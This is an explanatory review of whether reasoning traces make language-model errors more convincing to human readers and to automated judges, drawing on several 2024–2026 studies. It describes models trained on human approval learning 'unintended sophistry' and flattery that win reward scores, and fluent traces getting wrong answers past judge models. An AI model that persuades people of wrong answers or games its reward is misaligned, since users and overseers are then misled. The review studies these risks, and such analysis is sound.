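# Do reasoning models trained on imperfect supervision pose a distinctive risk of convincing errors?

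## What is the concern, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. This approach has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Reasoning models still make mistakes, and some researchers worry that a long trace makes a wrong answer easier to believe, and that faulty training examples or rewards make this problem worse.

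Some people who build reasoning models have raised this concern themselves. In *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make a model's confidence track the correctness of each step. They warned that models with stronger reasoning may give "more convincing outputs even when they are wrong", which is a risk in high-stakes settings, and asked for careful evaluation before deployment. Some months earlier, in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) warned that more persuasive and logically consistent outputs could be used to spread misinformation or could give automated systems too much authority. They recommended human oversight wherever the stakes are high.

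Both warnings appear in broader-impact statements, short passages in which machine-learning researchers say what harm their work might do. Neither group tested its warning. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and calibration (how well confidence matches correctness), but nobody in their experiments had to decide whether to believe an answer. The paper by He and colleagues lists the lack of any human judgement of reasoning quality as a limitation. The statements show that informed people take the risk seriously, but they are not evidence that it exists.

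Neither statement blames faulty supervision. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) does, arguing that a model rewarded for human approval might get better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. The paper calls this unintended sophistry because the developers never aimed for it. Whether the suspicion is reasonable depends on how training works.

### How developers train a reasoning model

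Training starts from a base model, which only predicts the next piece of a text. If asked for the capital of France, it may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. This example is from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs. Developers use several kinds of supervision to turn this predictor into a reasoning model.

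One is imitation, in which developers collect worked solutions and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of them. This is called distillation if another, usually stronger, model wrote the solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these collections range from about ten thousand examples to more than a million. That is far too many for people to read carefully, so developers filter them by machine. They usually keep the solutions that end in the right answer and discard the rest, a practice that Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe and then question in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*.

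Reinforcement learning does not use worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people prefer when they compare them. Because people are slow, developers generally train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and supply the scores. Verma points out that flattery and padding win higher scores from reward models, as well as approval from people.

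For tasks with a definite answer, developers can use an automatic check instead. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. The program or model that determines the reward is called the verifier. Flattery can't change the result of a comparison with an answer key. But most automatic checks give an answer-only reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps. A check can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

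A single model may go through all of this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, an influential open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers first trained it to imitate a small set of reasoning traces, some of which human annotators had corrected, and then used reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained the base model again on the whole collection. In a last round of reinforcement learning, fixed rules scored mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models scored everything else. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a similar progression from imitation through preferences to reinforcement learning. An error at one stage can therefore end up in the training data for the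 next.

### How supervision goes wrong on a rectangle

A toy problem from *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) illustrates the faults. The task is to find the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of length 3 and 2. The correct answer is 2 × (3 + 2) = 10. A faulty trace multiplies the sides and gives 6, the area.

Suppose a developer includes the faulty trace among the examples a model will be trained to imitate. Without a filter, the model is trained to confuse perimeter with area. A filter that checks the final answer removes the trace, because its answer is 6 and the correct answer is 10. But if the sides are 3 and 6, the correct method gives 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 and the wrong method gives 3 × 6 = 18, so the faulty trace passes the filter and goes into the training set.

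Human approval fails in a different way. In the earlier example of a rectangle with sides 3 and 2, a hurried rater who has half forgotten the perimeter formula might read a trace explaining that the perimeter covers the whole shape, so both dimensions must be used, and wrongly concluding that it is 3 × 2 = 6. The rater approves the explanation because it reads well, and the reward model learns to score similar explanations highly.

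An automatic check on the rectangle with sides 3 and 6 is blind to the method. The arithmetic of a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, makes this exact. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set it out, the algorithm samples a group of attempts at one problem and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

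Suppose the model makes four attempts. Two add all four sides and reach 18, one multiplies and reaches 18, and one adds only two sides and reaches 9. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each attempt that reached 18 gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the attempt that reached 9 gets about −1.73, so the attempt that multiplied is reinforced as strongly as each one that used the sound method. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states the general rule that training of this kind reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer.

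Among rectangles with whole-number sides, only the 3 by 6 and the 4 by 4 have numerically equal area and perimeter. Over a varied set of problems, multiplying the sides to find the perimeter would therefore give far more wrong answers than right ones, and training would remove the fault. The fault can survive where a bad method often gives the right answer, as a lucky guess does on a multiple-choice test. It can also survive if the answer key is wrong. If the key gives 6 as the perimeter of a 3 by 2 rectangle, training rewards multiplying the sides and penalises the correct derivation.

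Researchers also disagree about whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that it may not reflect this at all in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay of July 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies there that the model reasons as a human would, and that some of the critical results came from models that are now obsolete. The present concern does not depend on who is right, because a trace can persuade a reader whether or not it reflects the computation behind the answer. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because a reviewer will learn less from reading the trace carefully if the answer did not come from it.

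### How to count the errors that people believe

"More convincing" needs a measure. Suppose a reader accepts or rejects each of 100 answers from a model, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses the term "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 10 out of 90, or about 11%. Both rates count the same 10 answers but divide by different totals, so quoting one as the other can make the same reader look careless or careful.

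False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If a reader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, 25 of every 75 accepted answers are wrong, so false trust is 33%. If the model is right 99 times in 100, false trust drops to about half a percent, even though the reader is no better at spotting errors. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones because every style of explanation would have looked safe with a nearly perfect model.

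A rise in acceptance does not prove harm, because false trust can fall at the same time. In that experiment, participants who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of answers, while those who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 64.5%. False trust fell from 47.3% to 41.9% because most of the extra answers accepted were correct.

Stronger reasoning can make a model's errors more convincing and still leave the reader believing fewer of them. Suppose a better model gets only 10 answers in 100 wrong, but its errors are so plausible that the reader accepts 8 of them. The false acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, yet the reader now believes 8 false answers instead of 10, and false trust falls to about 8%. This is an improvement for an ordinary user, but it is worse for a hospital or a bank that employs the reader to catch the model's errors, because the reader now catches one error in five instead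 of one in two.

### Three claims and their tests

The concern combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Reasoning makes a model's errors more persuasive.
2. Imperfect supervision, meaning training signals that are sometimes wrong, causes this or makes it worse.
3. The resulting risk differs from the risks of other language models.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. A model with flawless supervision would still make some mistakes and explain them fluently, so the claim about persuasion could be true of it. The claim about supervision could also be true of models that write no long traces.

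An experimenter can test persuasion by showing the same answers, with and without the trace, to people who cannot easily work out the answers alone. Palod and colleagues did roughly this with high-school graduates and problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. If people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers more often, that would support the claim, most strongly if they did not also accept right answers more often. An unchanged or lower rate of accepting wrong answers would count against it. Language models that judge another model's output can stand in for people, and they have shown both patterns. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), strong judges sometimes became more selective when they saw the reasoning, but plausible traces could mislead even them.

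Such an experiment tests the effect of the presence of reasoning. Chen and colleagues warned about the strength of reasoning, and testing that requires comparing the errors of a weaker and a stronger reasoning model. This comparison is harder to make fairly because the stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors fall on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to notice them. Unless the experimenter matches the questions for difficulty, the effect of harder questions will be mistaken for the effect of more persuasive prose.

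The cleanest test of the claim about supervision is to train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy receives a signal with known errors in it. If readers then accept more of that copy's wrong answers, the errors in the signal caused the difference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* compares one model before and after training. This shows the overall effect of approval training, but it cannot separate the effect of the raters' mistakes from that of their sound judgements.

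The kind of error should matter here as well. When raters make mistakes, they favour answers that sound right, so their mistakes reward persuasiveness directly. Misprints in an answer key are unrelated to how an answer sounds, so there is less reason to expect them to make a model more persuasive. Yu and colleagues found that models which learned only from traces with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models which learned from correct ones, which is some evidence against a simple version of the claim. But they measured accuracy, and two equally accurate models may differ in how convincing their mistakes are.

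Testing whether the risk is distinctive requires comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it, using the same questions and the same readers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) has the right structure because it follows instruction-tuned models through imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation. It reports losses in trustworthiness, but in areas such as toxicity, bias and privacy, which provide little evidence about whether readers believe wrong answers. The claim would be supported if the reasoning model's explanations increased readers' acceptance of wrong answers more than ordinary explanations do, or if its errors escaped checks that work on other models.

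Evidence that ordinary models mislead people just as well would count against the claim that the risk is distinctive. Palod and colleagues also showed participants explanations that an ordinary model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the fact to defend DeepSeek-R1's answers. Participants accepted 66.0% of answers with these explanations and 64.5% with R1's own traces. The work on unintended sophistry dates from 2024 and concerns standard RLHF, so stronger evidence from it that approval training produces convincing errors gives less reason to think the problem is peculiar to reasoning models.

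## Do people accept wrong answers more often when they see the reasoning?

The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 54.0% when they also saw the reasoning trace. But the experiment was small, and there is other evidence that explanations written by language models can make people rely more on wrong answers.

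### An experiment with hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues recruited their high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether the AI's answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would earn only half the bonus.

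The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer, and the second also saw the full trace from DeepSeek-R1. The third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 defended the answer whether it was right or wrong. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 had to give reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

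| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it is 100% minus false trust. Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct, and guessing would give 50%.

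Seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 76.0% but hardly changed their acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's abstract says that traces and one-sided explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", which these results do not support for traces. The claim fits one-sided explanations better, since participants who saw one accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, although that is less than four points above the rate for the answer alone.

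The paper's tables are slightly inconsistent, and the difference between the two conditions is so small that its direction depends on which figures one uses. Because half the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate should equal 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. This gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or 55.2%, for the trace and 53.3% for the answer alone, which reverses the order of the two conditions.

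Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from 44.3% to 63.4% with the trace and from 44.2% to 63.8% without it. By a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, the trace could have raised or lowered the rate by up to 14 points. The same calculation puts the rise in acceptance of right answers between 2 and 28 points. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in the false acceptance rate. The real uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because each participant supplied several of the judgements.

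The paper's significance tests do not answer the question either, because they all compare some condition with the two-sided explanation, and none compares the trace with the answer alone. Of the twelve tests on participants' judgements, two gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants judged less accurately with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). A strict correction for twelve tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and neither result would meet it.

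The two-sided explanation is still the most promising of the five. Participants who saw it accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, but the difference from the answer alone could easily be chance (p = 0.156). It made people more sceptical than the trace did, so they rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The added scepticism is useful when missing an error does more harm than rechecking a right answer.

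### When the trace makes sense to the reader

The overall rate was 54%, but it differed sharply depending on whether participants said, after each judgement, that the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Palod and colleagues report for the trace condition.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
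|---|---|---|
| Participant found the trace helpful | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55 of 62 (89%) |
| Participant did not find it helpful | 11 of 49 (22%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |

When a trace made sense to them, participants accepted the answer almost regardless of whether it was right. This is the experiment's best evidence for the worry about convincing errors. It may also explain why the average effect was so small, since participants found only 56.5% of R1's traces helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided explanations. A model that wrote clearer traces might persuade people more often.

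However, the split could also reflect the order of the questions. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had decided the answer was wrong may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the clarity of the traces while keeping the answers the same.

The effect of a trace also seems to depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, 46.7% of their judgements were right with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Their false trust was 43.9% with the trace and 45.9% with the two-sided explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, their accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the results do not support the idea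 that traces are most dangerous for people who cannot check the answer.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Most users of commercial products never see a raw trace. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead. For one of the experiment's problems, an integral, R1's trace starts to use a symmetry rule, checks whether the rule is always valid, derives it again and then works through the integration line by line. The summary states the rule and reports the result "after performing the necessary calculations". The one-sided explanation gives a full derivation with no expressions of doubt.

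R1 answered that problem correctly. If it hadn't, a reader could in principle have found the faulty line in the trace, but the summary contained no calculation to check. Participants who saw summaries accepted 51.0% of wrong answers, so the results do not show that summaries are more dangerous. Summaries also did little to improve accuracy, which was 56.2% with a summary and 53.8% with the answer alone. Commercial summaries may work differently from the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote for this experiment.

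Some products display text that is hardly reasoning. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) point out in *Watching AI Think* that chatbots increasingly show statements of intent, such as a promise to be supportive. In their experiment, people described a bad habit or a painful situation to a chatbot. Some of them saw a "thinking" message promising either empathy or evidence-based expertise for five seconds before the advice appeared. The researchers generated the advice with the same instructions in every condition, but participants described the chatbot that promised expertise as trustworthy and competent, and the one that showed no thinking as less warm and less interested in them. The experiment did not test whether people followed bad advice, but it shows that a display can affect trust without containing anything a reader could check.

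### Which errors people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether people notice and reject faulty reasoning. They took 400 social situations from a benchmark that labels the behaviour in each as morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each situation they prepared one model verdict that matched the label and one that contradicted it. Each of the 800 participants judged one item, which consisted of a picture, a short description of the situation, and the model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict.

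The researchers started from error-free reasoning and planted one error in most of the items. Some items left out a step the verdict depended on, others contradicted an earlier statement, and others added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

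| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing premises were by far the hardest errors to spot. Removing a premise raised the share of participants who reported an error by only about 24 points, from the 15.5% who reported one even in clean reasoning. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to catch a missing premise they have to notice that something is absent. People also leave out premises in ordinary conversation and expect the listener to supply them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case it is debatable whether they overlooked an error.

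The finding matters because missing steps were also the most common fault in explanations that six vision-language models wrote for such situations. These models also had the most trouble with missing steps when asked to find errors.

People who missed an error in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as if there had been none. Their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for reasoning without errors and 1.99 among people who noticed the error. This comparison cannot show that noticing an error lowers trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for faults.

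The verdict had a much larger effect than the reasoning. With clean reasoning, average agreement was 5.86 when the verdict matched the benchmark and 2.54 when it did not. Coherent reasoning did not persuade most people to accept a moral verdict they found wrong. These participants could rely on their own moral views, whereas the high-school graduates in the exam experiment often had no opinion of their own about the answer. Park and colleagues did not include a condition without reasoning, so their results show which faults people miss but not whether reasoning makes people accept more wrong verdicts.

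People can be very good at finding errors when the reasoning is short and the problem is easy. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine explanations that GPT-5 wrote in six formats. The tasks included school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about supplied documents. The explanations had about four steps, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them.

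Plain step-by-step text worked best. Participants found the faulty step in 95.5% of cases and reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations. When GPT-5 first wrote a plan and then carried it out, participants found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound explanations. Yet the plan format was the most popular, with 26% of the votes against 22% for the plain steps, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing a format.

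Several differences could explain the contrast with the exam experiment. Anyone comfortable with school arithmetic can redo four steps, but few people can check a long trace about an integral they could not solve. Lim and colleagues also told participants to look for a faulty step, which ordinary users may not think of doing. They planted the errors in problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and such errors may be easier to find than the mistakes a model makes on problems that are too hard for it.

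### Length and confident wording

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance of wrong answers did not rise steadily with the length of the explanation, as it should if long explanations impressed people. The researchers showed 24 working adults 15 critical-thinking questions with explanations from GPT-5. For seven of the questions, they changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the steps no longer supported the answer.

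Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong outputs when these were short (confidence interval 13% to 42%), 54% when they were of medium length (36% to 71%) and 31% when they were long (17% to 49%). These intervals are wide, and with only seven wrong outputs across the three lengths, one unusually difficult question could have produced the whole pattern. The longest output had only 150 words, so the study provides little evidence about traces that run to several pages.

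The evidence on confident wording is somewhat better. Park and colleagues changed a few words in their explanations to make them sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed, so a survey measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

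The meaning of this effect is less clear, because the three rates appear to include explanations without planted errors, where reporting an error is a false alarm. The rates average 46%, which is close to the average over all items and well below the 58% for items with planted errors. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

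In everyday use, how a chatbot words its answer is only weakly associated with whether users check it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 user replies to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of replies, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it. When the answer expressed uncertainty, requests for support were about 10% more common relative to acceptance, and disputes about 4% more common.

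Visible reasoning traces had no consistent association with the kind of objection users made. In one of the two collections of conversations, traces were associated more with disputes than with requests for support, and in the other the pattern was reversed. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were wrong, and users may have checked some answers elsewhere without saying so.

### Overreliance on explanations in general

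People follow wrong answers from language models even when the explanation is visibly poor. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an assistant. They were right 67% of the time when the assistant was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. Inconsistencies in the assistant's explanations made participants less confident but had no reliable effect on how often they were right.

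Earlier work supports the worry more than the exam experiment does. Palod and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which used general-knowledge questions and found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on the wrong ones, which does not fit easily with the result for Theta. Palod and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with an AI system whether or not it was right. None of these studies used the traces of reasoning models, so the tendency they describe does not depend on such models.

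Making people more suspicious is only a partial remedy. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) found that language models could change people's beliefs in informal debates, but people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected an AI was involved. This helps only if people are critical mainly of wrong answers. In another study summarised by Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of discouraging overreliance on a model's advice. These reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the model when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

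## Are automated judges misled by fluent reasoning?

Fluent reasoning badly misleads weak judges and sometimes misleads strong ones. Developers use judge models, which assess other models' output, to grade benchmark answers, filter training data and supply rewards. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because the explanation reads well, both may become supervision for the next model. Mittal and Arike (2026) warn in *C²-Faith* that flawed reasoning can spread unnoticed this way.

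*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that judge models usually err towards accepting wrong answers. In one of those studies, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, while a rule-based program accepted none. Deliberate attacks can make judges far more lenient, but judges also often accept wrong answers that come with ordinary explanations.

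### Judging with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi directly measured how the reasoning trace affects judges. Each judge assessed the same answers with and without the trace, on 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (factual questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH500 (competition math problems).

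The researchers report "overconfidence", the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted. Dividing it by the share of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rate. On Natural Questions, 76.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were wrong. When Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge and saw only the answers, its overconfidence was 38.2%, so its false acceptance rate was 38.2 ÷ 76.8, or about 50%. The table gives false acceptance rates calculated this way for six of the ten judges.

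| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, answer alone | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

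All seven judges that Tu, Ni and Bi classed as weak accepted more wrong answers when they were shown the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude accepted far fewer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that strong judges use the reasoning as evidence.

Some of this improvement came from greater caution, since Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers when it saw the trace. Its overall agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8% on these answers. If half the answers had been right, seeing the trace would have lowered Claude's accuracy from about 81% to 74%. The instructions may have contributed, because judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A judge with mild doubts therefore counted as rejecting the answer, and traces often include expressions of doubt.

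The paper misprints Claude's acceptance and overconfidence figures on HotpotQA. They are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B and contradict the other figures in Claude's row. Those other figures imply that Claude accepted about 13% of wrong answers without the trace and almost none with it, and that it rejected 23% of right answers without the trace and 82% with it.

The results matter for anyone who uses a judge to filter training data. Without a filter, 77% of the answers to Natural Questions would be wrong. If Qwen3-8B filtered them by reading only the answers, 66% of those it kept would be wrong. If it also read the traces, 75% would be wrong, hardly better than with no filter. With Claude as the judge, reading the traces would lower the figure from 51% to 31%, but it would also lead Claude to discard many right answers.

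A judge that does well on facts may do badly on mathematics. The researchers collected 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems. Claude accepted 49 of the wrong answers without the reasoning trace and 38 with it. GPT-4o accepted one without the trace and six with it, and Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without it and 59 with it. The GSM8K results are less informative about false acceptance because only about 30 of Qwen3-8B's answers to those problems were wrong.

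More recent judges show a similar split. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text, while *How Long Reasoning Chains* covers only text. The rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points when they saw a plain explanation, 13.8 points with step-by-step reasoning, and 12.5 points with deliberate persuasion. For open-source judges, it fell by about 20 points in each case, but two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

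In that experiment, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously labelled "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. In a control where the added text offered no support for the answer, they accepted only 10%. Most of the reversals therefore came from the content of the explanation, and setting it out in steps made little difference.

### Do stronger models fool judges more?

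Even strong judges did badly when DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and traces. These are the converted results for Natural Questions:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Without the traces, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers and 30% of Qwen3-8B's. With the traces, it accepted a larger share of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's. Question difficulty alone cannot explain this reversal, although DeepSeek's errors probably fell on harder questions.

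Still, these results do not show that judges get steadily worse as the generator, the model that writes the answers, gets stronger. When the judges could see the reasoning trace, GPT-4o accepted 29%, 37% and 38% of wrong answers from three Qwen3 models of increasing size, and 87% of those from DeepSeek. Claude accepted 8% from the smallest Qwen3 model, 2% from the largest and 63% from DeepSeek. The jump with DeepSeek may be due as much to how it writes its traces as to its general ability.

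Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models both as generators and as judges, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. To measure how well judges caught errors, they kept only the problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and sampled one wrong answer per problem from each generator. Strong and weak generators were therefore judged on the same problems.

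In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same general pattern in all three subjects. The pattern also held for two judges that reasoned at length, for a judge with 235 billion parameters and for two other sets of instructions.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the cause with a probability problem. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, 25 have two odd numbers and one has two 2s, so the sum is even in 26 of them and the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

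Llama-3.1-8B identified the cases correctly, then also counted the pairs with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge identified the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, but calculated correctly from there and reached 25/36. The same judge repeated GPT-4o's reasoning, called it "logically sound" and accepted the wrong answer.

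A larger analysis supports this explanation. The researchers used another model to check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these obvious errors. Their remaining mistakes more often resembled GPT-4o's, where one false assumption leads to a consistent but wrong solution.

Other factors could account for some of the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may be prone to the same mistakes. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right, because automatic checkers sometimes miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. Wrongly rejected answers would make up a larger share of a strong model's supposed errors. The researchers reduced this problem by rechecking rejected answers with several other programs and models.

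The effect does not depend on long reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B wrote its solutions with extended reasoning switched off, and the other generators were ordinary models. The finding therefore supports the idea that more capable models make more convincing errors, but provides little evidence that reasoning models are special in this respect.

When the model generating the answers was strong, replacing the small judge Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o helped little, because both judges missed most of the errors. Filtering with a judge can still slightly reduce the share of wrong answers. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o lowered Qwen3-4B's error rate from 6.2% to 4.6%.

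Gupta and Joshi cite the drop from 68% to 17% as a reason to suspect that judges get worse as the model they are training improves. But Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, and Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

### What judges notice in a trace

Tu, Ni and Bi tested which features of a trace influence judges by inserting four irrelevant statements into traces for Natural Questions, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another version, they made the statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100.

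GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of all answers with the original traces, 18.4% when the traces opened with the four true statements, and 39.2% when they ended with them. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% with the original traces to 61.0% when the opening statements were true and 47.6% when all four were false. But GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when all four were false (23.4%) than when all were true.

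The researchers conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy affect judges. The test shows that judges react to obvious disorder, but not that they become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In this set 44.8% of the answers were right, but GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of all answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. The inserted facts were irrelevant to the question, so the doubts they caused had nothing to do with it.

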